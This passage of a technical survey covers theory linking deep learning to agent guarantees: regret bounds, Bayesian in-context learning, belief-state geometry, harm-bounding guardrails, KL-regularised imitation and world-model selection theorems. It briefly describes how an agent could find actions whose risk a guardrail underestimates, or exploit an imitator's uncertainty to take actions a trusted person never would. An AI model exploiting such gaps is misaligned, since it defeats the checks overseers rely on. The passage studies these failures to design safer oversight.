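These theorems are still far from neural networks. For a robot with 100 positions, 4 moves and episodes of 10 steps, the bound on regret over T episodes is about 20,000·√T. Regret can't exceed about 1 per episode, so the bound is uninformative until T passes 400 million, ignoring constants. A robot with a camera has vastly more states. Appel and Kosoy say their algorithm is not computationally efficient, and they leave open whether a fast one with √T regret exists. Kosoy and Pathak's fast algorithm of 2026 covers only a restricted linear class, and none of these algorithms is gradient descent.

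The definition of regret could still be useful before anyone closes that gap, because it applies to any policy, however it was produced. If deep learning theorists could show that training yields low regret of this kind, then the network would achieve nearly the guaranteed value even in a world it can only partly model. This implication from low regret to value is the sort of agent theorem that line 3 requires, although its relevance to safety depends on whether the reward accounts for the relevant harms.

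Kosoy has also looked for partial models that are less closely tied to reward. In *Ambiguous Online Learning* (2025), a learner may predict several labels at once. The prediction is correct if one of the labels is right and the true hypothesis rules out none of them. She proves that the lowest achievable number of mistakes falls into one of three classes, up to logarithmic factors. The aim was to learn a model by adding one part at a time, but she reports in her announcement of the paper that her attempts to turn the framework into efficient algorithms for this have not produced much so far, and that she is more optimistic about other approaches.

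### Is a theory of agents necessary?

Given this distance, some researchers would rather study deep learning. *Science of Deep Learning more tractably addresses the Sharp Left Turn* argues that stronger assumptions about future systems make research easier but are more likely to be false. It considers the assumption that future systems will be neural networks the best compromise, and arguably safer than the assumption that they will maximise expected utility. One of its examples is the hypothesis that networks learn many separate skills roughly in order of usefulness, which would make a sudden jump in general ability late in training unlikely. The article accepts that other researchers contest such findings. It also argues that a network may acquire the wrong goal because of how training works, so a general theory of agents has little to offer on that problem.

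Kosoy told Petillo that she would want full generality even if a theory of deep learning existed, partly because that is the right level for defining what makes a system "aligned". She gives a more technical reason in the discussion of *Ambiguous Online Learning*, which is that a system that infers its goal from data is safe only if it generalises correctly, so a safety guarantee needs a rigorous guarantee of generalisation. She also expects the definition of a person's values to refer to the kind of performance guarantee that the person's behaviour satisfies, which would mean inferring goals from behaviour.

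How much agent theory an argument needs depends on the property P it is meant to establish. If P concerns a collision rate, engineers can define it by sensor measurements, and the agent theorem is a few lines of arithmetic. A science of deep learning that predicted the collision rate would then be enough. But if P is that an assistant does what its users want in a project nobody has fully specified, engineers would lack a definition of P to check outputs against, even if a perfect theory of deep learning could predict every output. *Science of Deep Learning more tractably addresses the Sharp Left Turn* concedes much of this in allowing that the approach can't help construct an ideal utility function.

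Kosoy also makes a stronger claim, which is harder to defend. If people fail to understand some aspect of intelligent agency, she argues, an AI that lacks it is probably too weak to protect humanity from dangerous AI, and an AI that has it is probably unaligned, because only a small share of possible AIs are aligned. But people often use things safely before they understand them, as long as they stay within the range where they have experience. Builders relied on steel long before anyone could explain its strength. Her answer to this objection assumes that a protective AI would have to work far outside its training distribution. Someone who expects safety to come from many limited systems, each used within a tested range, has no reason to accept her conclusion.

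A commenter on the deep learning article gives another reason for a general theory. Human values would have to survive the arrival of transformers that surpass people, and then of whatever those transformers design, which may not be a neural network. Facts about gradient descent would not cover these successors. The point is sound, but it may affect the order of the work more than the need for it, because trustworthy early systems could help develop the theory needed for later ones.

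Slow progress is weak evidence that agent theory is intractable, because so few people work on it, yet it is the main evidence offered. Kosoy's proposal on the funding site Manifund to pay for a third researcher at CORAL raised nothing. Deep learning theory has had far more researchers and has also produced few results about unfamiliar inputs. A reviewer of Kosoy's status report thinks that safety research based on AIXI is overrated compared with plans to automate alignment research. Another reviewer asks what the automated researchers would work on, and suggests the problems on Kosoy's list.

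## Whether trained networks approximate Bayesian agents

Theorems about ideal agents would apply to a trained network if the network behaved like one of those agents. The most direct way to link them is to assume that the network is approximately Bayesian, so that it responds to its input data as if it had started from a prior and updated it by Bayes' rule. This assumption has a mathematical basis for prediction, because a Bayesian predictor minimizes the loss that developers use to train language models.

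### Log loss and Bayesian prediction

That loss, the negative log probability of the actual next token, is called log loss. Suppose a network trains on sequences of coin tosses, each from a single coin. Half of the coins are fair and half land heads 90% of the time, but the data doesn't show which are which. Among 1,000 coins of each kind, about 810 biased coins and 250 fair ones start with two heads. Of these, about 729 biased coins and 125 fair ones land heads again. So after two heads, the third toss is heads in 854 of 1,060 cases, or 80.6%.

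If the network gives heads a probability of q after two heads, its average loss there is

−0.806·ln q − 0.194·ln(1 − q)

This is 0.532 for q = 0.9 and reaches its minimum of 0.492 at q = 0.806. Bayes' rule gives the same q. After two heads, the posterior probability of the biased coin is 76.4%, so the average of the hypotheses' predictions, weighted by their posterior probabilities, is 0.764 × 0.9 + 0.236 × 0.5 = 0.806. This average is called the posterior predictive.

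The argument works for any mixture of tasks. Let p be the true distribution of the next token after a given history, across all training tasks, and let q be the network's prediction. The average loss after that history is the entropy of p, which doesn't depend on the network, plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between p and q, which is zero only when q = p. The distribution p is the Bayesian posterior predictive when the prior probability of each task is its share of the training data. Training can therefore produce a network that adapts to new data in its input while its parameters stay fixed, which is called in-context learning.

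The result describes the best possible predictor but does not show that gradient descent finds it. It also does not constrain the network's predictions on histories that never occur in training, since those predictions do not affect the loss.

### Learning to act

Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) extended this argument from predictions to decisions in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a transformer on many tasks to predict the best action in each from a record of earlier actions and rewards. They could work out the best action because they had created the tasks. They call the result a decision-pretrained transformer.

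Suppose that, given a certain record, the left lever is best with 70% probability across the training tasks. Log loss is lowest if the network gives the left lever a probability of 0.7. A network that picks actions with these probabilities is in effect doing Thompson sampling, which means acting on one hypothesis drawn from the posterior. It explores by pulling the right lever 30% of the time, although the training objective did not reward exploration.

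Lee and colleagues prove that a network that matches the training distribution exactly behaves just like posterior sampling, the general form of Thompson sampling. It therefore inherits the regret bound for that algorithm. Over K episodes of H steps, with S states and A actions, expected regret is at most of the order of

C·H^(3/2)·S·√(A·K)

leaving out logarithmic factors. C limits how much more common any task can be in use than in training. A task that makes up 1% of training and 50% of use requires a C of at least 50, and if a task is missing from training, no finite C is large enough.

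In experiments with five options to choose from, the transformer matched Thompson sampling and another standard exploration algorithm. It was also tested in a dark 10 × 10 room with 20 goal positions it had not seen in training. Given a record of random moves with an average total reward of 1.1, it achieved an average of 61.5. For tasks with several steps, however, the proof uses a slightly different training procedure from the one in the experiments.

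The guarantee also depends on mistakes being reversible. In the earlier two-environment trap, the agent that was 60% sure of environment 1 succeeded with probability 0.6 by choosing A. Thompson sampling chooses A only 60% of the time, so it succeeds with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52.

### A theorem that joins the parts

Lin, Bai and Mei (2023), in *Transformers as Decision Makers*, replaced the assumption of an exact fit with a bound for finite data. In their setting, one algorithm collects n records of T rounds each, in environments drawn from a fixed distribution. An expert labels each round with an action, and the transformer learns to predict the labels. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the expected total reward of the trained network differs from the expert's by at most

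c·T²·√ρ·(√[ln(N·T/δ)/n] + √ε)

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here c is a constant, N measures how many distinguishable networks the architecture allows, and ε measures how far the best of them falls short of the expert. If the expert uses information that is not in the record, such as the true best action, the comparison is with the expert's average behaviour given the record. For a decision-pretrained transformer, that average is Thompson sampling.

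The factor ρ compares the expert's behaviour with that of the algorithm that collected the data, and equals 1 if they are the same. If the algorithm chooses randomly between two actions while the expert always takes one particular action, ρ doubles with every round. After 20 rounds, ρ is about a million, and the same guarantee needs about a million times as much data.

The bound on imitation is useful only if some transformer can represent the expert, so Lin and colleagues construct such transformers by hand. One approximates LinUCB, an algorithm that favors the option with the highest plausible payoff when payoffs are linear in known features. Its number of layers grows roughly as √T. Another reproduces a near-optimal algorithm for finite Markov decision processes with episodes of H steps, using 2H + 8 layers, or 28 when H is 10. These results show that suitable parameters exist, but not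 that training reaches them.

Joining the two results with the known regret bound for LinUCB gives a bound on the trained transformer's average regret, of the order of

d·√T·ln T + T²·√[ln(N·T/δ)/n]

where d is the number of features. This has the form of a composite argument. The bound on imitation is the learning claim, the regret of LinUCB is the agent theorem, and the linking assumption is that new environments come from the same distribution.

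The theorem's guarantee requires an enormous amount of data. In one of the paper's experiments, T was 200, d was 5 and A, the number of options, was 10. The paper's upper limit on ln N grows as T^3.5·d²·A³, which is about 3 × 10¹² here, ignoring constants and logarithms. Reducing the second term to 0.1 per round would take on the order of 10¹⁹ records. The eight-layer transformer in the experiment performed about as well as LinUCB after training on 100,000 records. The theorem explains why imitation can succeed, but not why so little data was enough.

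The theorem's largest assumption is that training finds the network that maximises the likelihood of the expert's actions over the whole class. The theorem does not show that gradient descent finds this network. The earlier proof for neural policy gradients covered the training procedure but required the features to stay almost fixed. No result considered here covers both optimisation and realistic feature learning.

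The two sets of experiments also gave different results on unfamiliar tasks. Lee and colleagues found that their network could handle levels of noise, and even a type of reward, that were not in its training data. Lin and colleagues report that in early experiments their transformers did not generalise well to shifted rewards or more rounds. Both findings are compatible with the theory, which guarantees good behaviour only on the training distribution.

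### Belief states inside networks

A network could match Bayesian predictions on its test data by using a shortcut, so researchers have looked inside networks for the quantities that Bayesian prediction requires. They use hidden Markov models, in which a process moves between hidden states and emits a token at each move. The belief state is the posterior over hidden states given the tokens so far.

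*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives as an example a process that endlessly repeats 0, 1 and a random bit. Before seeing any tokens, an observer thinks all three positions are equally likely and predicts 0 with probability 1/2. After seeing 1 and then 0, the observer again predicts 0 with probability 1/2 but has a different belief state. If the next token is 0, this observer knows that the one after it must be 1, whereas an observer who had seen only that 0 would give 1 a probability of 2/3. The belief state therefore contains information about later tokens that the next-token prediction leaves out.

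Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on such processes and recorded the residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer passes to the next. They fitted a linear map from these numbers to the correct belief states. For a process with three hidden states, the correct belief states form a fractal pattern in a triangle, and the map recovered this pattern from the 64 numbers in the final layer. The pattern emerged gradually during training and also appeared in data not used for the fit. The pattern disappeared when they shuffled the belief states among the inputs.

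A second process had 36 belief states, many with identical next-token predictions. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between the true belief states with an R² of 0.95 (1 would be a perfect match), and distances between next-token predictions with an R² of 0.31. The network therefore kept information that the next prediction did not need. The representation was spread across layers, and the researchers found it only by combining them all. They did not test whether the network calculates its belief states by anything like Bayes' rule.

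Bayes' rule updates a belief one token at a time, but a transformer's attention mechanism processes earlier tokens in parallel. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) derives a version of belief updating that fits this parallel processing and uses it to predict attention patterns and intermediate representations. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) reports belief geometries in several architectures, including some geometries that are more compact than any ordinary hidden Markov model of the same data.

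These networks were trained on the same processes they were tested on. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead gave six existing language models 20,000-token sequences from 40 hidden Markov models, most of them designed for the study. Linear maps recovered the belief states from the language models' activity with a peak R² of 0.83 to 0.99. When the researchers replaced the corresponding part of the network's activity with an unrelated belief state, its predictions became much worse, so the network uses this information.

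Qwen3.5-9B, the main model in the study, typically predicted only as accurately as an ideal predictor that looks at the last three to five tokens. Its intermediate layers often contained enough information for better predictions, but the model did not use all of it. A good linear fit is therefore weak evidence that the output is close to Bayesian, and regret depends on the output. Balcells and colleagues had also selected processes that the models could predict well.

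The fit is weaker in natural-looking text. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) generated ordinary text with a language model while adding one of eight hidden influences to the model's internal activity at each token. The influence usually stayed the same and occasionally moved to a neighbour on a ring. A small transformer trained on the text represented the correct belief about the influence with an R² of 0.49. The influence with the highest decoded probability was the true one 57.7% of the time, against 76.2% for an ideal observer. A control network trained on text where the influence could jump to any other still reached an R² of 0.41, so much of the result comes from recognizing the eight influences rather than knowing how they change.

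### The prior that networks learn

Even if a network is perfectly Bayesian, its performance depends on its prior. Two related hypotheses, if true, would give reason to expect a good one. Kosoy conjectures that transformers already learn a frugal universal prior. The other hypothesis is that deep learning is a tractable search for short programs that explain the data. Both concern what training tends to find, but Kosoy's also requires that the result permit efficient planning.

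In *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, Lucius, Kaarel and Dmitry discuss a possible mechanism for the program search. Suppose every program has 100 bits, and one rule fixes 20 of them while another fixes 30. The first leaves 80 bits free, so 2⁸⁰ programs implement it, compared with 2⁷⁰ for the second. A randomly chosen program is then 1,024 times as likely to implement the simpler rule. If a network's parameters work like program bits, simple functions occupy far more of the parameter space than complex ones. The LLC measures a similar freedom in the parameters around a particular solution.

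Work on small networks offers some support for the idea that trained networks approximate Bayesian agents. In 2022, Power and colleagues trained a transformer to add numbers and take the remainder after division by a fixed number. It first memorised the training examples, then much later began to answer new ones correctly. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues found that the later solution represents numbers as angles and adds them with trigonometric identities. Both solutions fitted the training data, yet training moved from the memorised answers to the compact method. But these are networks that people have managed to understand, so they may not be typical.

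The parity problem counts against the strong form of the hypothesis. Suppose a network must learn whether a fixed but unknown subset of 100 input bits contains an odd number of ones. The rule takes only 100 bits to describe, and linear algebra can find it from somewhat more than 100 examples. Gradient descent has difficulty finding it because, as with the product x₁x₂x₃ on its own, there is no simpler part to learn first. Dmitry argues that training favours solutions reachable by small changes from earlier ones, and Lucius agrees that the volume argument is a simplification. If they are right, the learned prior depends on the path of training as well as on the length of the program.

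Parity does not refute Kosoy's conjecture, since a frugal prior need not include every rule that some efficient algorithm can learn. Some evidence also supports the conjecture. Kosoy expects such a prior to build models out of parts, and *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) reports that transformers trained on the interactions of several agents represent a separate belief state for each agent. Language models also succeed on newly invented processes, as one would expect if they had a broad prior.

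None of this tests the conjecture directly, because nobody has yet defined the frugal universal prior. With a definition, researchers could list simple environments that the prior makes easy to learn and compare a transformer's errors on them with the predicted bound. Repeated failures on such environments, despite enough data and a large enough network, would count strongly against the conjecture. The program-search hypothesis would be in doubt if researchers found that networks often generalise well without any compact algorithm that accounts for their answers.

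### Bounds on harm from a Bayesian predictor

A trustworthy Bayesian predictor could support a safety guarantee even if the agent it monitors is not trustworthy. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that estimates the probability of harm from each candidate action and blocks the action if the estimate is too high. Because the true theory of the world is unknown, the guardrail bases its estimate on the most pessimistic theory that remains plausible.

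Suppose four theories remain, with these invented figures:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Probability of harm from the action |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.900 | 0.1% |
| B | 0.080 | 0.5% |
| C | 0.019 | 40% |
| D | 0.001 | 100% |

The posterior-weighted average probability of harm is about 1%, which would be badly wrong if C were true. The guardrail instead ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps each theory whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. With α = 0.004 it keeps A, B and C, so its estimate is 40%.

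The guarantee depends on choosing α below δ·P*, where P* is the prior probability of the true theory. If the true theory generates the data, its posterior probability can fall through bad luck, but the expected value of 1 divided by that probability never rises. The posterior therefore has at most a δ chance of ever falling below δ·P*. For example, if P* is 0.1 and δ is 0.05, there is at least a 95% chance that the true theory's posterior stays at or above 0.005 at every step. As long as it does, the true theory remains among those the guardrail considers, and the true probability of harm never exceeds the estimate. The proof does not need independent examples, so the data can depend on earlier actions.

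It requires the true theory to be one of the hypotheses. Kosoy's work on partial models is meant to avoid this assumption, called realizability. It also becomes very cautious in a complex world. If the true theory takes 100 bits to describe and has a prior probability of 2^(−100), α must be below about 4 × 10^(−32). Almost any theory that has not been ruled out could then block an action.

Bengio and colleagues saw this trade-off in a simulation with ten actions, where a reward above a threshold counted as harm and ended the episode. The guardrail blocked almost everything when α was close to zero and allowed frequent harm when α was close to one. At intermediate values, it performed about as well as a guardrail that used the ordinary posterior average.

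In this toy problem, the researchers could calculate the posterior exactly. For real systems, they suggest training a neural network to estimate it, so the guarantee would again rest on the assumption that a trained network approximates a Bayesian. They list correcting the network's errors as an open problem, and warn that the agent could learn to find actions whose risk the network underestimates.

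### Staying close to an imitator

Another proposal is to train a network to imitate a trusted person and then penalise an agent for departing from it. Developers often do something similar when they train a language model for reward, with a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the original model. The best policy under this penalty has a simple form, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives:

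π(y) ∝ π₀(y)·e^(R(y)/β)

Here π₀(y) is the imitator's probability for the answer y, R(y) is the reward, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), Cohen and colleagues warn that this may not constrain a capable agent if the imitator is Bayesian. Suppose the trusted person would never take a certain action, but the imitator isn't sure of this and gives the action a probability of one in a million. If the action earns 1 more than any alternative and β is 0.05, the formula multiplies its relative probability by e²⁰, or about 485 million, so the agent takes it about 99.8% of the time. If the imitator had given the action a probability of zero, the agent would never take it, however large the reward.

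A Bayesian imitator's probabilities reflect its uncertainty about the person it imitates, and the agent exploits that uncertainty. Cohen and colleagues recommend a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible model of the person gives it. If one such model rules an action out, the agent can't take it. They prove that, for a small enough plausibility threshold, this constrains the agent at least as strongly as the trusted person's own policy would. However, the remaining options may be too few to act on, in which case the system has to ask a person for help.

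### Where the approximation fails

Both of these safety methods depend on small probabilities, whose accuracy average log loss barely measures. Suppose one input in 100,000 describes a dangerous action, and on that input an ideal predictor would assign a 99% probability of harm but the network assigns 1%. The KL divergence on that input is about 4.5 nats, which adds only 0.000045 nats to the average. A network could be very close to Bayesian on average and still be wrong about every dangerous action. If an agent searches for actions to which the network assigns a low probability of harm, these errors may no longer be rare.

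A trained network's prior is harder to determine by testing. Lee and colleagues and Lin and colleagues chose the distribution of tasks in their experiments, but a large language model's prior depends on its training text and inductive bias, and nobody can directly measure the probability it assigns to a particular theory of the world. To choose a safe value of α when using the bound on harm, engineers would need a lower limit on the probability assigned to the true theory.

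## What an agent's competence proves about its world model

A network's prior is hard to measure, but engineers can count how often the network succeeds. Some theorems about agents show that any system competent at enough tasks must contain accurate information about how its environment works. They assume nothing about the system's architecture or training, or about whether it approximates a Bayesian. Researchers call such results selection theorems, and *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) applies the name to results about decisions under uncertainty. A composite argument that used such a theorem would not have to assume that the network is a particular kind of agent.

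### Goals and failure rates

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent can always see the current state and can eventually get from any state to any other. The probability P(s′|s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′ never changes. The agent receives a goal instead of a reward, and its policy maps the goal and the history so far to a single action.

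The goals are statements in linear temporal logic, a formal language for describing sequences of events. A basic goal names some acceptable states or actions and requires one of them now, at the next step, or eventually. A larger goal can be a sequence of basic goals in a fixed order, or several such sequences joined by "or". A goal's depth is the number of basic goals in its longest sequence. For example, a maintenance robot's goal may be either to complete a series of repairs on a machine or to find an engineer and report the fault. The robot's best choice is the option that is more likely to succeed, so we can learn something about the two probabilities of success from what it chooses.

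An agent is competent to depth n with failure rate δ if, for every goal of depth n or less,

P(success) ≥ (1 − δ) × (the highest P(success) of any policy)

If the best policy would succeed half the time and δ is 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 45% of the time. The standard is relative to the best policy, so failing at a goal that no policy could achieve does not count against the agent.

### How choices reveal probabilities

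Suppose a robot's push opens a stiff door with probability 0.3, and the door closes again after each attempt. The robot must first press button A or button B, then push the door 25 times. It achieves its goal if it pressed A and the door opens at most k times, or if it pressed B and the door opens more than k times. Nothing it does after pressing the button changes the odds.

| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k openings | Better button |
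|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.34 | 0.66 | B |
| 7 | 0.51 | 0.49 | A |
| 8 | 0.68 | 0.32 | A |

As k increases, an optimal robot switches from B to A at k = 7, which gives an estimate of 7/25 = 0.28 for the door. With a failure rate of 0.1, the robot may still press B at k = 7, because 0.49 is more than 90% of 0.51. It can't press B at k = 8, so the estimate is at most 8/25 = 0.32. Anyone who can give goals to the policy and observe its first action can make this estimate without pushing the door or examining the network. Repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and result recovers a complete world model.

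The switch always occurs near the median number of openings, which is close to the average. Each attempt uses two basic goals and the button uses one, so 25 attempts correspond to a depth of 51. Richens and colleagues prove that, for n greater than 1, the estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

With n = 51 and δ = 0.1, the denominator is 50 × 0.9 = 45. For P = 0.5, the error is at most √(0.5/45), or about 0.11. For the door, the limit is about 0.10, although the estimates above were off by only 0.02. Even an agent that achieves only a tenth of the possible success rate (δ = 0.9) must contain an accurate world model if it does so for long enough goals. For P = 0.5, the limit on its error falls from 0.32 at depth 51 to 0.03 at depth 5,001.

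The theorem puts almost no constraint on the estimated probabilities of rare events. For P = 0.001, the error can be as large as 0.007, nearly seven times the probability. Such an event has a 97.5% chance of never happening in 25 attempts, so an optimal agent presses A even when k is 0, just as it would if the event were impossible, and the estimate is zero. Its choice at k = 0 would change only with 693 attempts, a depth of 1,387. When an agent with δ = 0.1 gives an estimate of zero, the true probability could be as high as about 0.029.

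This is a serious limitation for a safety argument. If each of the 20 movements in a delivery has a 0.001 chance of causing a collision, about 2% of deliveries will end in a collision, but a world model recovered with goals of depth 51 could predict none.

### The experiment and the exception for immediate goals

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible results in each state. They trained ten agents on each amount of data, from 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour. The table gives the average error in the recovered transition probabilities.

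| Goal depth | 500 training steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely on some goals, so its worst-case δ was 1 and the theorem gave no useful guarantee. The recovered models were still fairly accurate, and their average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the goal depth the agents could handle at a fixed average failure rate. This suggests that good average performance may be enough to recover an accurate model, but does not prove it.

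The design of the agents limits what the experiment can show. Each agent had built an explicit world model from its experience and used it to choose the first action, although the procedure did not have access to this model. With 10,000 steps, an agent would have seen each combination of state and action about 100 times. Estimating a probability of 0.2 by counting over 100 trials gives an average error of about 0.03, so most of the remaining error may have come from the agent's own estimates. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover an existing model, but does not test whether a network trained without an explicit model acquires one.

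Agents that pursue only immediate goals are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that if every goal must be achieved directly after the first action, even an optimal policy implies no bound on any transition probability. Suppose each of two switches turns on a lamp with the same probability. Pressing either one is optimal whether that probability is 0.01 or 0.99. An agent can choose well in such cases by knowing which action is best, without knowing how likely it is to work.

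### Random policies, hidden states and simpler goals

The original theorem requires that the agent never choose at random and that it see the whole state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both requirements. If the policy can be random, δ must be below 1/2, because an agent that tosses a coin between the two buttons always succeeds half the time. That is at least half the best possible rate, yet we can learn nothing from its choices. The error limit is also larger. With 25 attempts, δ = 0.1 and P = 0.5, it rises from 0.11 to about 0.19, and for P = 0.001 it is about 0.07.

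The result still holds if the agent can't see where it is, even when every state looks the same. The goals have no time limit, so an agent that wanders at random will eventually reach the door and push it as often as necessary. Only the first action requires any knowledge. Cifuentes points out that the result depends on stating the goals in terms of the true states. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent may not need to know the underlying probabilities. A penalty for taking too long might also make the result false.

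This case shows how specialised the required competence is. The goals are in effect questions about probabilities, and the agent's first action is the answer. The theorem would not apply to an agent that was very good at ordinary deliveries but bad at choosing the right button.

However, simpler goals are enough to recover a world model. With 25 attempts, the original goal covers all 2²⁵ (about 34 million) possible sequences of openings and failures. Cifuentes uses goals with only two sequences, such as one opening or 25 failures in a row. For deterministic policies, the error falls in proportion to (log n)/n, faster than the general limit of 1/√n. Rare events remain difficult because they require many attempts. If an event has a probability of 0.001, an optimal agent would prefer the goal "it happens on a single attempt" to "it never happens in n attempts" only when n reached about 6,900.

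### Competence under distribution shift

All of these results concern different goals in an unchanged environment. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) instead keeps the goal fixed and changes the environment. It describes an environment by a causal model, which consists of a graph with arrows from causes to effects and, for each variable, its probabilities given its direct causes. A distribution shift is an intervention on this model, such as fixing a variable's value or adding noise to it. The agent knows what has changed but can't retrain.

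Richens and Everitt's main theorem is that, for almost all decision tasks of the kind they study, the optimal decisions under all such shifts determine the causal model of everything that affects the outcome, including variables the agent can't observe. If the agent has some regret, the recovered model is approximate and may miss weak causal links. Its errors grow in proportion to the regret while the regret is small. They also recovered causal models from simulated agents with limited regret in 1,000 random environments, each with a binary decision and two hidden variables.

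The proof again uses the point where a decision changes. Suppose a doctor should treat only the patients who have a certain disease, but can't tell which ones do. On a new ward, an infection gives the disease to a random fraction q of the patients. If a fraction p would have had it anyway, the total fraction with the disease is q + (1 − q)p, and an optimal doctor starts treating everyone when this reaches one half. If the doctor switches at q = 0.375, then p must be 0.2.

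Shifts can also reveal the direction of cause and effect. Medical records may show that a disease and a fever occur together, but either could cause the other. A drug that lowers the patient's temperature would cure the disease only if the fever caused it. A system that makes good decisions both with and without the drug must therefore get the direction right.

The theorem requires robustness to shifts in every variable in the environment, and it covers only decisions, such as diagnoses, that do not change the variables that affect the outcome. Richens and Everitt expect it to extend to agents that act on their surroundings, because the second restriction mainly simplifies the proof. They compare their theorem with the good regulator theorem of 1970, which is much weaker than its common reading, that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it. The "model" in that theorem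 can be a policy that takes the same action in every state.

Richens and colleagues observe that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same environment. For example, a planner can be optimal for every goal in one environment by knowing how a disease and a fever change together, without knowing which causes the other. So a robot's competence at many goals in one warehouse is not evidence that it understands what will happen after a distribution shift.

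### What behaviour leaves open

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate how far an observer can predict a system's choices in a new environment after watching it long enough in its training environment. They assume that the system chooses whatever its internal causal model predicts will give the best results, and that it is "grounded", meaning that its predictions about the effects of each decision are correct in the training environment. The observer sees the decisions and their results but not the internal model.

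The main example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments A and B for five equally common types of patient. Two types have good blood pressure, and A works for one of them and B for both. The other three have poor blood pressure, and A works for one of them and B for one. Now every patient also takes a drug that gives them good blood pressure. The observer knows what to expect for the first two types but has never seen the other three with good blood pressure.

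| Number of the five types helped when all take the drug | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| First model: A helps none of the other three, B helps two | 1 | 4 |
| Second model: A helps all of the other three, B helps none | 4 | 2 |

Both models fit all the earlier data exactly, and no amount of observation in the original environment could distinguish them. But a system with the first model would choose B, while a system with the second would choose A. Across all models that fit the data, B's advantage ranges from −0.4 to 0.8.

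Sometimes the data determine the choice. Suppose 80 of 100 patients already have good blood pressure, and treatment B helps 70 of those 80 while treatment A helps 40. B leads by 30, and the other 20 patients can reduce that lead by at most 20, so the system must choose B. In general, the observer can rule out a decision if its disadvantage in familiar situations is larger than the unfamiliar ones could make up. Evidence from several environments narrows the range further.

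Bellot and colleagues prove that nobody can rule out any decision if the observer and the system know only that some variable will change, not how. Weaker assumptions about the system also widen the range. When its beliefs about the training environment may be wrong by up to 0.1 on a standard measure, the lower limit on B's advantage falls from −0.4 to −0.55. The limit falls to −0.64 if the system pursues a substitute for the intended outcome that agrees with it in at least 90% of the cases where the intended outcome is good. If the substitute has no connection to the intended outcome, the system's behaviour gives no information about the choice.

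Some properties of a system's internal model cannot be determined from its behaviour, however much of it an observer sees. Under one definition, a decision is fair if it would have been equally good for the same person had that person belonged to another group. Bellot and colleagues show that any behaviour is compatible both with an internal model under which the system's decisions are fair in this sense and with one under which they are very unfair. Behaviour does, however, place limits on how much harm the system expects its decisions to cause.

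### Competence as a premise

Engineers must establish an agent's competence over a whole class of goals to use a world-model theorem in a composite argument. The number of goals grows extremely fast with depth, but the proof uses only some of them. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and resulting state, which makes 50,000 goals if each combination has 25 thresholds. Testing this many might be possible for a toy environment, but not for a robot with a camera.

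Testing is also circular. The failure rate is relative to the best possible success rate, which depends on the transition probabilities. Engineers who knew those probabilities would already have the world model they hoped to extract.

Theories of learning usually provide averages, which are not enough here either. An average failure rate of 0.1% over the 50,000 goals is compatible with total failure on 50 of them, which is enough to leave us with no information about two transitions. The average alone would guarantee a failure rate of at most 10% on every goal only if it were at most 0.0002%. A more promising claim about inductive bias might be that training favours networks that answer all such questions by the same method, so that success on most of them implies success on the rest. None of the theories of deep learning described earlier can yet show this for realistic networks.

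Even if the premise holds, the conclusion covers only what the agent knows. A robot that knows which shelves are unstable could avoid them or knock them over, depending on its goals, and inferring those goals is a separate problem. Richens and colleagues suggest using the extracted model to check the agent's plans, since several safety proposals need an accurate model of the environment. The extracted model could supply the estimates of harm for a guardrail like the one Bengio and colleagues propose. Those estimates would be least reliable for rare harms, because the model may miss rare transitions.

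The theorem also implies a limit on what an agent can do. If developers could show that a system lacks accurate information about some process, then the system must do badly at some long goals involving that process. Richens and colleagues argue on these grounds that no agent can be reliably competent over long horizons in a world that is too hard to learn. But the theorem does not identify the goals at which the system would fail, so the system may still succeed at the dangerous ones.

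### Encoded in the policy or represented in the network

It is also unclear what it means for an agent to "contain" a world model. The theorem shows that someone can calculate the transition probabilities from the policy's responses to many goals, but not that the network itself calculates them. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) notes that researchers use "world model" for very different things, and that even a policy can count as implicitly containing one. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not show whether the agent uses a model to plan, or what it knows in any deeper sense.

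For example, a lookup table could store the right button for every goal. The procedure would extract a world model from the table even though the table predicts nothing. A network might similarly use a separate rule for each goal, in which case no single part of it would represent the probability that the door opens.

The objection is weaker than it looks for this family of goals. An optimal agent's answers for the door change only once as k increases, so the shortest way to store all 25 is to store the value of k at which they change. That value is already a rounded version of the door's transition probability. Training would plausibly favour storing something similar in a network that has to fit answers about thousands of transitions into a limited number of parameters, but this is not part of the theorem.

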